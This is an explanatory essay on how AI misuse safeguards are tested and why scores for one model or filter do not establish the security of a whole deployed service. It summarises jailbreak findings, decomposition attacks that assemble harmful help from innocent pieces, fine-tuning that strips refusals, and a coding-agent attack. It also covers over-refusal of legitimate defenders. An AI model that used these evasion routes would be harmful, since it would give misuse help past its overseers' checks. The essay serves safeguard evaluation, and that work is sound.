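# Whether robustness tests of AI safeguards measure the security of the whole deployed system

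## What safeguard robustness tests measure

In a safeguard robustness test, a tester tries under controlled conditions to get harmful help from an AI model, to learn how well the protections around it work. Companies that build large AI models run these tests before and after release, as do government institutes, nonprofits and specialist security firms. The tests mostly cover severe harms, especially help with biological or chemical weapons and with attacks on computer systems. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a paper from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by developers to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. An input or technique that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak.

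Most safeguards depend on the developer hosting the model, so that users reach it over the internet and the developer can run checks before, during and after each answer. Once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy without those checks. According to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, nearly every safeguard except the model's own safety training then becomes infeasible, and users can undo that with further training. The tests described here concern hosted models.

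### One request, from login to answer

A person who asks a chat app for help with a stalled experiment on a respiratory virus could be a vaccine researcher or someone who intends to cause harm.

The service checks the account first. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that verifies users' identities, so that a person whose account it has closed cannot easily open another. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists stolen identities among the limitations of identity checks.

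The message then reaches an input filter, a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs. In Clymer and colleagues' design, this filter runs on every request, rejects harmful ones immediately and logs the incident. If the filter lets the message through, the model may still refuse, because the developer has trained it to decline such requests. Refusal training changes the model's behavior but leaves the underlying capability in place, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so a jailbreak can recover it.

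Some developers also monitor the model while it works. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can screen that text. A monitor can also track the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable widely released model, describes an activation monitor for higher-risk uses. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

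An output filter screens the model's answer. Running a powerful filter on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so developers often put a lighter one in front of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the filters around Anthropic's Claude models, describes a system whose first filter passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger second one. This system adds 3.5% to computation, while another design in the same comparison adds 150%. The structure matters for testing because the stronger filter can only block what the first one passes to it.

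Account review comes last, sometimes long after the model has answered. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. It may then add monitoring, move the account to stricter settings, or suspend or ban it. Services differ in which of these checks they use and in what order.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts such measures into three classes, as part of a five-step plan for evaluating them:

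- **System safeguards** prevent a person who already has access from obtaining harmful behaviour. A real-time monitor is an example.
- **Access safeguards** keep threat actors away from the system altogether. The institute's example is a scheme that gives vetted users a less restricted or more advanced model.
- **Maintenance safeguards** keep the other measures effective over time, for instance through rapid repair of newly found weaknesses.

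The terminology is not quite settled. Elsewhere, the AI Security Institute distinguishes "model-level" safeguards, such as safety training, from system-level ones, and the Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction. Readers therefore have to check whether a claim about "system-level safeguards" includes the model's trained refusals.

### The basic measures

All the common measures are shares, and each depends on what the tester counts and what the tester divides by.

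**Attack success rate** is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack obtains harmful help, as scored by a stated grader. An attacker who succeeds only on the tenth attempt at a request has a 10% success rate per attempt but has still obtained the answer. In one of its tests, OpenAI therefore counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. The same model scores lower under that rule as *n* grows, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

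The measured success rate also depends on the grader that decides which attacks succeeded. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, used three automated evaluators and counted a response as a success only if it passed all three. They scored how far the response complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the combined grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses. A grader with errors of that size understates the success rate against a weak target, but can overstate it against a very strong one, where real successes are rare.

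**Refusal rate** is the share of requests that the model or service declines. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% may overstate the attack success rate, because a response that is not a refusal can still be vague, wrong or useless. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, partly addressed this problem when it tested Astra for OpenAI by counting "soft" refusals, responses that do not substantively answer the question. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio had noted that the remaining responses vary in risk. The refusal rate also depends on which requests are tested. OpenAI built one fixed set of prompts by instructing attacker models to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those GPT models could be expected to score low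 on it.

The **false-positive rate** is the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. It should be reported with any refusal rate, because a service that refused everything would be perfectly robust but useless. In SecureBio's test, according to OpenAI, Astra's safeguarded configuration refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it also allowed fewer benign requests (95.3%, compared with 99%). Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the filters on its Claude Fable 5.1 model and expects them to keep blocking some benign uses.

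Figures from ordinary traffic look far smaller. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's public chat service, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. These are shares of everything that users ask, and most people never ask about pathogens. A biologist who works close to the filter's boundary will meet refusals much more often than either number suggests. (The 2.3% in the FAR.AI study is something else again, an error of the grader, with no legitimate user on the receiving end.)

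A **universal jailbreak** is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK institute, contrasts it with a one-off toxic remark. A serious harmful project needs many accurate answers, which a universal jailbreak supplies. Studies define the term differently. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. Clymer and colleagues use a much stricter definition: the technique must turn any question into one that yields the same response as unrestricted access would. A technique that works on 80% of requests in a domain meets the first definition but not the second, so "no universal jailbreak found" can describe quite different levels of security.

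### Four objects of a test

To interpret a score, readers also need to know what was tested. A tester might test any of four things, and published results do not always make clear which.

The narrowest test target is the bare model, with no filters or monitors around it. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak evaluations this way and states that they measure only one layer of its protections. Such a test shows what training has achieved, and its result can apply to other deployments of the same model. Anthropic, for example, expected its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to show similar levels of alignment (roughly, behaving as intended) because they share the same underlying model. That shared model would not be a reason to apply a result about one's filters to the other.

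A tester can instead examine one filter, usually by running it on labelled examples and counting how many dangerous ones it flags. OpenAI did this for Astra's misuse monitor with borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team and synthetic examples. The resulting detection rate does not show whether anyone would have obtained harmful help, because the model might have refused the requests that the monitor missed.

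A more demanding test covers all the safeguard layers on one access route, such as an app or an interface for software developers. OpenAI reports that four private firms attacked Astra and its safeguards through a special testing interface, which showed them which stage had blocked a request. The firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that yielded help with developing exploits, and the company added countermeasures. Timm and colleagues also attacked complete hosted systems, but only with direct calls to each provider's chat interface for developers and static attacks, which do not change in response to the target's answers. Their finding of no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol applies only to static attacks through those interfaces.

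The broadest target for a robustness test is the whole deployed service, meaning every route and its accounts, reviews and repairs. Clymer and colleagues note that this is awkward to test all at once because testers who keep getting banned spend less time looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results erratic. They propose turning bans off, telling testers when they would have been banned, and having a separate team measure how hard it is to regain access after a ban. Even an evaluation of the whole service may therefore consist of tests of its parts.

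Two of the Astra figures are easy to confuse because they describe different objects. The 91.5% refusal rate comes from OpenAI's account of its work on the model layer, while SecureBio's 82.9% describes a configuration with safeguards. The figures cannot be compared, because the first test used requests about cyberattacks and the second used requests about biology, with different prompts and scoring. The lower figure for the configuration with safeguards is therefore not evidence that adding them made the model less safe.

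### Layers and access routes

A deployed service differs from a full set of layers because an attacker can choose among routes through it. The attacker has to get past every layer, but only on the route they choose.

An office building might have a locked door, a receptionist and a badge gate at the front entrance, and a loading bay with a single lock at the back. A burglar who uses the front entrance must get past all three defences. Adding a second receptionist makes that entrance harder to pass but makes no difference to a burglar who uses the loading bay. Adding another entrance never makes the building harder to enter, and can make it easier. Even a skilled tester who spent a year on the front entrance would learn nothing about the lock at the back.

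Adding layers therefore makes a system harder to attack, while adding routes gives attackers more ways in. But an extra layer adds less protection than it seems to if the trick that defeats one layer also defeats the next. An attacker can also use several routes together. OpenAI's threat model includes a user who spreads individually permissible steps over different sessions, accounts, products and tools and combines the results. An account ban may protect several routes at once if the developer applies it to all of them.

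The same model can have quite different safeguards depending on how users access it. OpenAI runs a monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra itself in most of its products, but not in its Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In another interface, the monitor checks some requests only one by one and cannot pause the conversation automatically. The monitor guards against the model's own misbehaviour more than against misuse, so its absence does not in itself give an attacker an opening. OpenAI also sets different thresholds for acting against accounts in different products. Where customers can train a model on their own data, the Frontier Model Forum warns that refusal training may be less robust.

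Sometimes the difference is intentional and very large. Under its standard settings, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involve writing proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that demonstrate a security flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access configuration for vetted security defenders, it completed 92%, according to OpenAI. The company designed this configuration to give defenders an ability they need. But a refusal score from the standard settings would badly mislead anyone who used it to judge what an attacker could do with a stolen defender's account.

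Good and bad test results do not carry equal weight for a reader judging the whole service. A jailbreak that gets through every layer on a public route is a vulnerability in the service, however secure the other routes are. A jailbreak of the bare model may or may not be one, depending on the filters. If a test finds no jailbreak on one route, the other routes are still untested. There is no standard method yet for drawing further conclusions. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models and deployments. Developers and testers publish scores for models, filters and single interfaces, but customers and regulators have to make decisions about services, so they need to know what a score on one part lets them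 infer about the whole.

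## Stating the security claim the tests must support

A test can support a claim only if some possible result would count against that claim. "Our model resists misuse" is too vague to meet this condition. If testers get harmful instructions through a cloud reseller, the developer can answer that the claim covered only the model, not the reseller's service. The developer can also answer that the model did resist misuse if the testers needed three weeks to succeed. An evaluator therefore has to write the claim down before testing starts, in enough detail that the developer and a sceptic would agree on what would refute it.

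The AI Security Institute suggests that developers base safeguard requirements on rules they already have. For example, a usage policy may forbid users to carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model. The institute would turn that into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from being able to carry out such attacks, and would add the threat actors the developer has in mind and the assumptions it makes. This makes the safeguards, rather than the user, responsible for preventing misuse. The requirement still doesn't specify how much attacker effort the safeguards must withstand or how much help they may let through.

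### From a slogan to a testable claim

Suppose a developer offers one model through a chat app, an interface for programmers and a cloud reseller, and wants to claim that the service is hard to misuse for biological weapons. The table restates this claim in terms specific enough that a tester could refute it. The figures are invented.

| Part of the claim | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
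| Harm | "Misuse" | Usable answers to 200 requests about making or enhancing dangerous pathogens, all too hard for freely available models |
| Attacker | "Bad actors" | One person with a biology degree, $5,000, 100 hours and ordinary paid accounts |
| Service | "Our model" | The app, the programmers' interface and the reseller, with the versions and settings in force on a stated date |
| Residual help | "Resists" | The attacker gets usable answers to at most 5% of the requests, counting all retries |
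| Legitimate use | Not mentioned | Safeguards block at most 2% of working biologists' requests |
| Assumptions | Not mentioned | No insider helps the attacker, and the attacker has no stolen account with vetted access |

The harm line specifies hard requests because easy ones show little about what the model adds. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers an attacker who runs a weak model on their own computer and can also query a stronger model with safeguards. The relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much better the attacker does with both models than with the weak one alone. If the weak model alone solves 60% of a question set and the attacker solves 65% with both, the uplift is only 5 percentage points, even if the strong model never refused. The paper finds existing datasets too easy to measure the uplift that strong models provide on realistic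 misuse tasks.

The same paper gives a reason to count completed tasks as well as single answers. Its attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, asks the strong model each one, and has the weak one assemble the results. A service could refuse all 200 openly harmful requests and still help such an attacker complete the task. To cover this attacker in its claim, a developer has to add whole tasks to the harm line.

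Time is a convenient unit for the attacker line because it can combine the effects of different safeguards. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, each tester's score is the time spent evading safeguards plus the time it would take to recover from any bans. The 100 hours in the table could therefore include hours lost to bans that never happened in the test. Stating the attacker's budget also makes the developer's aim more realistic. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends making attacks require more resources as a long-term strategy, partly because nobody can eliminate risk entirely.

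Two attackers with the same budget may still differ in language and location. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that local regulations, infrastructure and institutions affect what counts as meaningful help, so the same answer can be low-risk in one place and dangerous in another. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Conversation length also matters. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth. If the tests use only single English messages, the security claim should cover only attackers who send such messages.

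For the service line, the evaluator has to name the whole configuration, because one safeguard's effect can be mistaken for another's. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examined biology assistants that added controls downstream of a model provider's own safeguards. Two configurations built on an Opus model appeared to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. When the researchers separated the effects, the provider's blocking accounted for 55.3 points of this selectivity, and the two downstream controls accounted for −4.3 and 0.0. A customer who moved those controls to another provider's model would have kept none of the measured protection. The study concludes that evaluators should assess the deployed access path rather than the control a configuration is named after.

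### How much harmful help is tolerable

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* gives a theoretical reason why an open service cannot both remain useful and guarantee that no harmful help gets through. An honest virologist can describe their work to the model, and an attacker can copy the description word for word. If the service has only copyable evidence like this about how people will use an answer, it cannot give the virologist useful answers without also giving the attacker some help. The paper derives the exact worst-case minimum of that help. A trusted credential can improve this tradeoff because it is harder to copy and carries information about actual use, but requiring one means access is no longer fully open.

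The developer therefore needs a tolerance above zero and has to choose it before seeing the results. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems according to the consequences of failure, accepts a claim about a rate only if the upper confidence bound on that rate is at or below a threshold fixed in advance. The threshold also determines how many trials the test needs. At 95% confidence, a threshold of 10% requires 29 trials without a failure, and a threshold of 0.1% requires 2,995.

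Scoring by percentage of requests still gives every answer equal weight, however harmful it is. A service that leaks ten answers found in any textbook would score worse than one that leaks a single answer removing the hardest obstacle in a weapons project, though the first service is probably safer. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends measuring risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. For the claim in the table, the developer could sort the 200 requests by severity and set a lower tolerance for the most severe.

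Without the line on legitimate use, a developer could satisfy the claim by refusing everything. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), four very different models scored within 0.08 of one another on harmful requests disguised by an encoding, but their scores spread over two-thirds of the range on benign requests encoded the same way. Some models were evidently reacting more to the strange appearance of the text than to its content, which a test restricted to harmful requests would not have shown.

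Defenders of computer systems face a similar problem. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 interactions from a US college competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but 12.2% were refused outright. The rate was 43.8% for hardening systems and zero for analysing logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacks. An average over all defenders would hide that difference, so the claim should specify whose requests the evaluator will count. The limit on refusals of benign requests also has to be absolute. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, two configurations distinguished harmful requests from benign ones, but the upper bounds on their benign refusal rates were 51.8% and 40.9%, far above the study's limit of 20%.

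Assumptions need the closest reading because they can exclude the most likely attack from the claim. If someone buys a stolen vetted account and gets everything they ask for, the claim in the table is still true. A regulator who worries about stolen accounts should reject the claim as too narrow, whatever the test results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes system safety assessments that check whether a critical system keeps working despite human error, insider threats or failed components. Such an assessment would test the "no insider" assumption.

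This judgement is still needed when a safeguard has a mathematical guarantee. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a paper on the theoretical limits of filters, distinguishes proving that a guarantee holds under stated assumptions from justifying reliance on it in a particular application. The paper's impossibility result does not determine how likely or how costly a successful attack would be, so both have to be measured.

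### The five steps and what each produces

The AI Security Institute's five-step plan starts with the security claim, and each step leaves the developer with something an outsider could examine.

1. The developer states its safeguard requirements. The product is a set of claims like the one above, with threat actors and assumptions.
2. It establishes a safeguards plan, a description of the measures it intends to use in the deployed system. The plan leaves out protection against theft of the model, and the developer may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers.
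3. It documents evidence of sufficiency. The resulting file can include attacks by expert testers, results on existing datasets and automated searches for weaknesses. Third parties should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer gathered.
4. It establishes a plan for regular assessment, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient. The product is a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The institute sees value in giving it to outside reviewers and in publishing a version, redacted if necessary.

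Step three allows tests of single components as well as tests of all safeguards combined. That is sensible, but it leaves much to explain in step five, where a developer with a claim about three routes and evidence about one filter has to show how the evidence supports the claim.

The evidence file should also contain results from tests without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI article, argues that companies should report tests from before and after they apply safeguards, and finds that most report only one kind. If a safeguarded service gives no useful help with a weapons task, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been capable of helping. In the second case, the result doesn't show whether the same safeguards would work if the developer put a more capable model behind them.

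At step five, a developer's own discretion can take over. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for proof that its deployment measures were sufficient. The framework listed possible ways to assess safeguards without explicitly committing to them, and left the eventual decision to an internal advisory group. That group might still decide correctly, but an outsider could not have known beforehand which result would stop a release.

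A fixed set of verdicts leaves less room for this. In *R-BED*, an applicable claim is "supported" within stated bounds, "refuted" or "unresolved". If the upper confidence bound exceeds the threshold, the claim stays unresolved, and *R-BED* warns against reading that as safe. It also grades the independence of whoever produced the evidence, on a scale that begins with the team that built or runs the system. Independent evidence can still be wrong, though, and if an outside firm tests only the chat app, its results don't cover the rest of the deployed system.

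### Why successful and failed attacks carry different weight

Pingyu Wu, Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu argue in a September 2026 paper that one successful attack shows that harmful help remains available, while a claim that little remains needs evidence about the whole system. This difference determines what can go into the step-five justification.

Let *h*(*r*, *a*) be the share of harmful requests that an attacker gets answered by using attack *a* on route *r*. The developer in the example claims that the largest value of *h*, over every route in the service and every attack within the budget, is at most 5%. This maximum must also cover attacks that combine several routes. A tester tries some attacks on some routes and finds the largest value among those. Apart from sampling and grading errors, the true maximum can be higher than the tester's figure but never lower. Every test therefore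 gives a lower bound on residual help, while an upper bound requires further evidence about the attacks and routes that nobody tried.

*Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gives an example of a high floor. Low-skill attackers got past the model's built-in safeguards with success rates of 98–100% in every domain tested. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged for anyone with access to the developer interface. These results refute any claim that low-skill attackers get little help from this service, whatever tests of other routes find. By contrast, FAR.AI did not find a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves open whether either whole service is secure.

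A single success always shows that an attacker can still get some help under the test conditions, but whether it refutes the developer's claim depends on the terms of that claim. One usable answer among 200 requests is a rate of 0.5%, which the claim in the table allows. Similarly, an attack that takes 300 hours does not refute a claim about 100 hours of effort.

Much of the published evidence covers only part of the deployed service. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and leave out some others, including access controls and monitoring after release. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier jailbreak studies for testing models without the filters used in deployment.

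Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that the many conference papers on red teaming language models do not, taken together, prioritise the right problems. It recommends putting clear product safety specifications ahead of abstract social biases or ethical principles, and modelling what real attackers might do. It also calls for work on whole systems, because deployment creates new threats and new defences, such as detecting and banning malicious users. The first two priorities correspond closely to the harm and attacker lines of a testable claim. Wu, Zhang and Yu's asymmetry concerns what a reader may conclude from a test rather than what researchers should test, so it would hold even if researchers had good reasons to keep testing parts.

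### The case for local scores

Researchers have good reasons to test one model or one filter on a fixed set of requests. Another laboratory can reproduce the score, whereas a deployed service changes during testing as the developer repairs weaknesses, bans accounts and updates filters, so a second team may be attacking a different system. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* also credits shared benchmarks with making research goals concrete and tractable and with spurring large community efforts. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a modular framework for testing attacks, defences and graders, argues that current benchmarks make comparisons between studies unreliable and proposes to fix this by standardising the parts better.

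Local scores also help engineers find the fault. If an attacker gets through a service with four layers, the team has to work out which layers should have stopped the attack, whereas a drop in one filter's detection rate after an update shows them where to look. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* argues for evaluating whole access paths, but it also depended on local measurement. It could show that the downstream controls contributed nothing only because it measured them separately from the provider's blocking.

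Regulators have a further reason to want standard tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes tests that guide development from tests that certify a system as ready. A product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot, but a regulator usually cannot, so it depends more on evidence that is comparable and open to challenge before release. A bespoke evaluation of one company's entire service may be more realistic but impossible to compare with a rival's. However, the lab also wants certifying evidence to withstand strategic optimisation. If the test is fixed and local, a developer that knows the test set can easily improve its score without making the service harder to misuse.

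Wang, Knight and colleagues can agree with people who publish filter scores that the scores help improve filters and that attackers choose their route. They disagree about where the next month of testing effort should go, and about how much a good score on one component should raise confidence in the whole service when evidence about the rest is missing.

On the second question, the critics have the better argument when a local score is the only evidence. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of one filter, starts from the observation that classifying prompts well does not establish how the filter changes the behaviour of the complete system. The study therefore compares a model without the filter, the same model with it, and a tiered version that also checks some of the answers. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position on alignment benchmarks in *Deployment-Relevant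 Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. The word "alone" matters because local scores can support a conclusion about a service if someone also supplies an argument about how the parts combine. Clymer and colleagues do this when they convert bans into attacker time. Such an argument brings its own assumptions, which a tester can then try to break.

An evaluator who has tested only the chat app's input filter could thus record a claim about that filter as supported under the tested conditions. The claim in the table would stay unresolved, however well the filter scored. To make progress on that claim, the evaluator would first have to check whether the app, the programmers' interface and the reseller are the only ways to reach the model.

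## Listing every way users can reach the model

An inventory of access routes lists every way someone outside the company can send requests to the model, and the protections on each. The developer in the example named three routes in its claim: a chat app, a programmers' interface and a cloud reseller. If there is a fourth, an attacker can use it even if the other three did well in testing, so the developer needs the inventory before it plans the tests.

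### Building the list

The developer can start with the computers that run the model. Each request arrives there with a credential, such as an app login, a customer's key or a reseller's account, so sorting a month of traffic by credential shows which routes people use. Someone else should search public sources, such as price lists, cloud marketplaces and the model menus in other companies' tools. A route with a published price but no traffic still counts, because an attacker could start using it. Independent evaluators often have only the public information, so they should ask the developer to state in writing that the list is complete.

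The search should cover at least:

- consumer apps on the web, phones and desktops, which may differ from one another
- programmers' interfaces, including old ones that the developer keeps running for existing customers
- cloud companies that resell the model
- products that other companies have built on it
- agent tools, in which the model edits files or runs commands for the user
- fine-tuning, where a customer trains a copy of the model on its own data
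- older models still on sale
- tiers with fewer restrictions for selected users

Fine-tuning is easy to miss because it usually appears as a feature of the API. It can change the model so much that earlier refusal scores no longer apply. For *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune, and found that the fine-tuned versions complied with most harmful requests. Newer models have since replaced those, so the result doesn't show how a 2026 model would behave, but it is still a good reason to list customers' fine-tuned copies separately.

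Older models belong on the list even if they are too weak to do much harm alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 74 hours of attacks on Fable 5.1 by the testing firm Trajectory Labs. The testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by collecting innocent-looking pieces from it and having a less capable model supply the critical steps. An older model with looser safeguards could supply those steps.

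The inventory needs five entries for each route. The first is the exact model version, because the rules can change between versions. Fable 5.1, for instance, lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 blocked more often. The second is the list of safeguards present, with the harm each is meant to stop. The third is who operates each safeguard, since that company can change it or switch it off. The fourth is what the user controls: messages, files, tools, settings or training data. The fifth is what has been tested, with the date and the kind of attack. If nothing has been tested, the evaluator records that, and it is often the most useful entry.

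Thousands of products may use a popular model, too many to test one by one. The evaluator can put products with the same first four entries in one row and start a new row whenever one of those entries differs.

### Why developers protect routes differently

Accidental faults can weaken the safeguards on a route, but many differences between routes are deliberate. Every filter adds computation and delay, which matter to a company that sorts millions of invoices a day and has little need for a biology filter. Privacy terms can also limit safeguards. If a provider agrees by contract not to store a business customer's conversations, a filter can still screen each message as it passes, but a reviewer can't read the conversations later.

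Developers also match safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's filters a wider safety margin because the model has stronger cyber capabilities, so they are more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. The filters on Claude Sonnet 5 missed some prohibited requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs. A weaker model may therefore have weaker protection by design, which is reasonable as long as the model is too weak to be useful to an attacker.

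Developers sometimes leave part of the safeguarding to their customers. For example, Anthropic requires business customers who serve minors to adopt additional safeguards. More commonly, customers control the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model before a user types anything. Anthropic writes the system prompt for its own app, claude.ai, but customers who build on its API write their own or use none.

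Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages to Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt. Through the API with no system prompt, 94.67% of its responses were harmless, compared with 99.53% with a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt. The share of harmful responses was about eleven times as high without the prompt (5.33%, compared with 0.47%). Fable 5.1 also scored below Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 without the prompt but above both with it. A customer who chose among the three by their scores with the prompt, then built a product without one, would have chosen the model with the highest share of harmful responses in that configuration.

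These percentages are weak evidence of how much harmful help users can still get from the finished service. Anthropic ran both tests without the real-time probes and monitoring that it adds in production, and it graded strictly. Many of the responses that lowered the score discouraged illegal drug use but included procedural detail. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the system prompt matters, because both tests used the same model. Anthropic encourages API customers to add such instructions, but its scores don't measure how many do.

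A developer that applied its strictest settings to every route to the model would block many of the people who defend computer systems, and it would fail the legitimate-use line of the claim. Developers therefore offer some users a less restricted configuration.

### One model in several configurations

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is sold to the general public with filters against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those filters for vetted users. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that, for now, only certain US organisations can get Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's trusted-access programmes. Anthropic used the same arrangement for the previous generation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that Mythos 5 was reserved for a small group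 of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also gives vetted defenders far more help with exploits under Daybreak Blue than it gives other users under standard settings. OpenAI uses the same model name for both configurations, while Anthropic uses two names for one model. Readers therefore can't tell from the name whether a test result applies to a given access route, which is one reason GovAI advises developers to report on each configuration.

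When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, most interfaces pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, to answer. Axios reported that in the previous generation this happened with certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and with some that could help someone copy the model's abilities into another model. A tester who gets an answer therefore has to find out which model wrote it. Anthropic relies on this switch when it concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, because the filters fired consistently across its cyber capability tests. That conclusion covers only requests that the filters catch. Since the switch exists only on "most interfaces", the inventory needs a separate row for the others, with a note of what happens to flagged requests there.

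Users can also reach Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use it, including companies that could not get direct access to Mythos 5.1. This may be quite safe, because a product that takes in code and returns patches gives users far less control than a chat window, and that narrow design can block much of what a filter would block. But the design is then a safeguard too, and someone has to test whether users can get anything besides patches out of the product, which attacks on Fable 5.1's filters would not show.

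### When another company builds the product

Third-party products make it harder to work out whose safeguards a test has measured. In a press release, Qoder (2026) claims more than 5 million registered users for its coding platform, where AI agents write and edit software. FAR.AI tested the platform's command-line tool in September 2026. In *Jailbreaking Qoder’s Cyber Safeguards*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the tool with four models, one each from the Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi families. Their adaptive attack relied on material that a coding tool reads from a project and that a plain chat interface doesn't have. The attack succeeded on 27 to 30 of the 30 malicious requests, which covered six areas, including malware, data theft and denial of service.

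A request made through Qoder has to get past both the model's refusal training and any protections the toolmaker has added, although the study's title attributes the safeguards to Qoder. The attack got past both, so the result doesn't show how much of the weakness came from the tool. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards had already failed almost completely in FAR.AI's earlier test, so some of these models might have done just as badly outside Qoder. Separating the two effects would require sending the same requests to the same model with and without the tool.

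*Breaking the Code*, a study of coding agents based on seven models from five families, gives some reason to expect that the tool through which users reach a model affects its vulnerability. It finds that turning a model into an agent makes it substantially more vulnerable. Models often refused at first, then reversed the refusal during later planning or tool use. A chat test that stops at the first refusal would count those cases as successes for the safeguards.

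Model rankings are designed to leave out this effect. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Identical conditions make the ranking fair but remove the differences between products. The leaderboard's good results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with the poor result for Qoder, which ran on other models. But they wouldn't justify confidence in a coding tool built on Fable 5 or Sol, which would need its own row and its own test.

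The row should also record where the model runs. If the toolmaker sends requests to the model developer's servers, the developer can screen them with its own filters. If the toolmaker hosts a copy of an open-weight model, only the toolmaker can add filters, and those on the developer's own chat app do not screen its requests.

Qoder also shows why the inventory has to state the harm each safeguard is meant to stop. Two months before FAR.AI published its test, Qoder announced a feature with three layers of security checks, two of which run only if the user agrees. The checks search the code that the agent writes for flaws, such as places where it could expose sensitive data. They help honest programmers avoid shipping vulnerable software, but malicious code can be free of such flaws. An inventory that recorded only "three layers of security" would badly overstate Qoder's protection against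 misuse.

### A restriction that covered only one product

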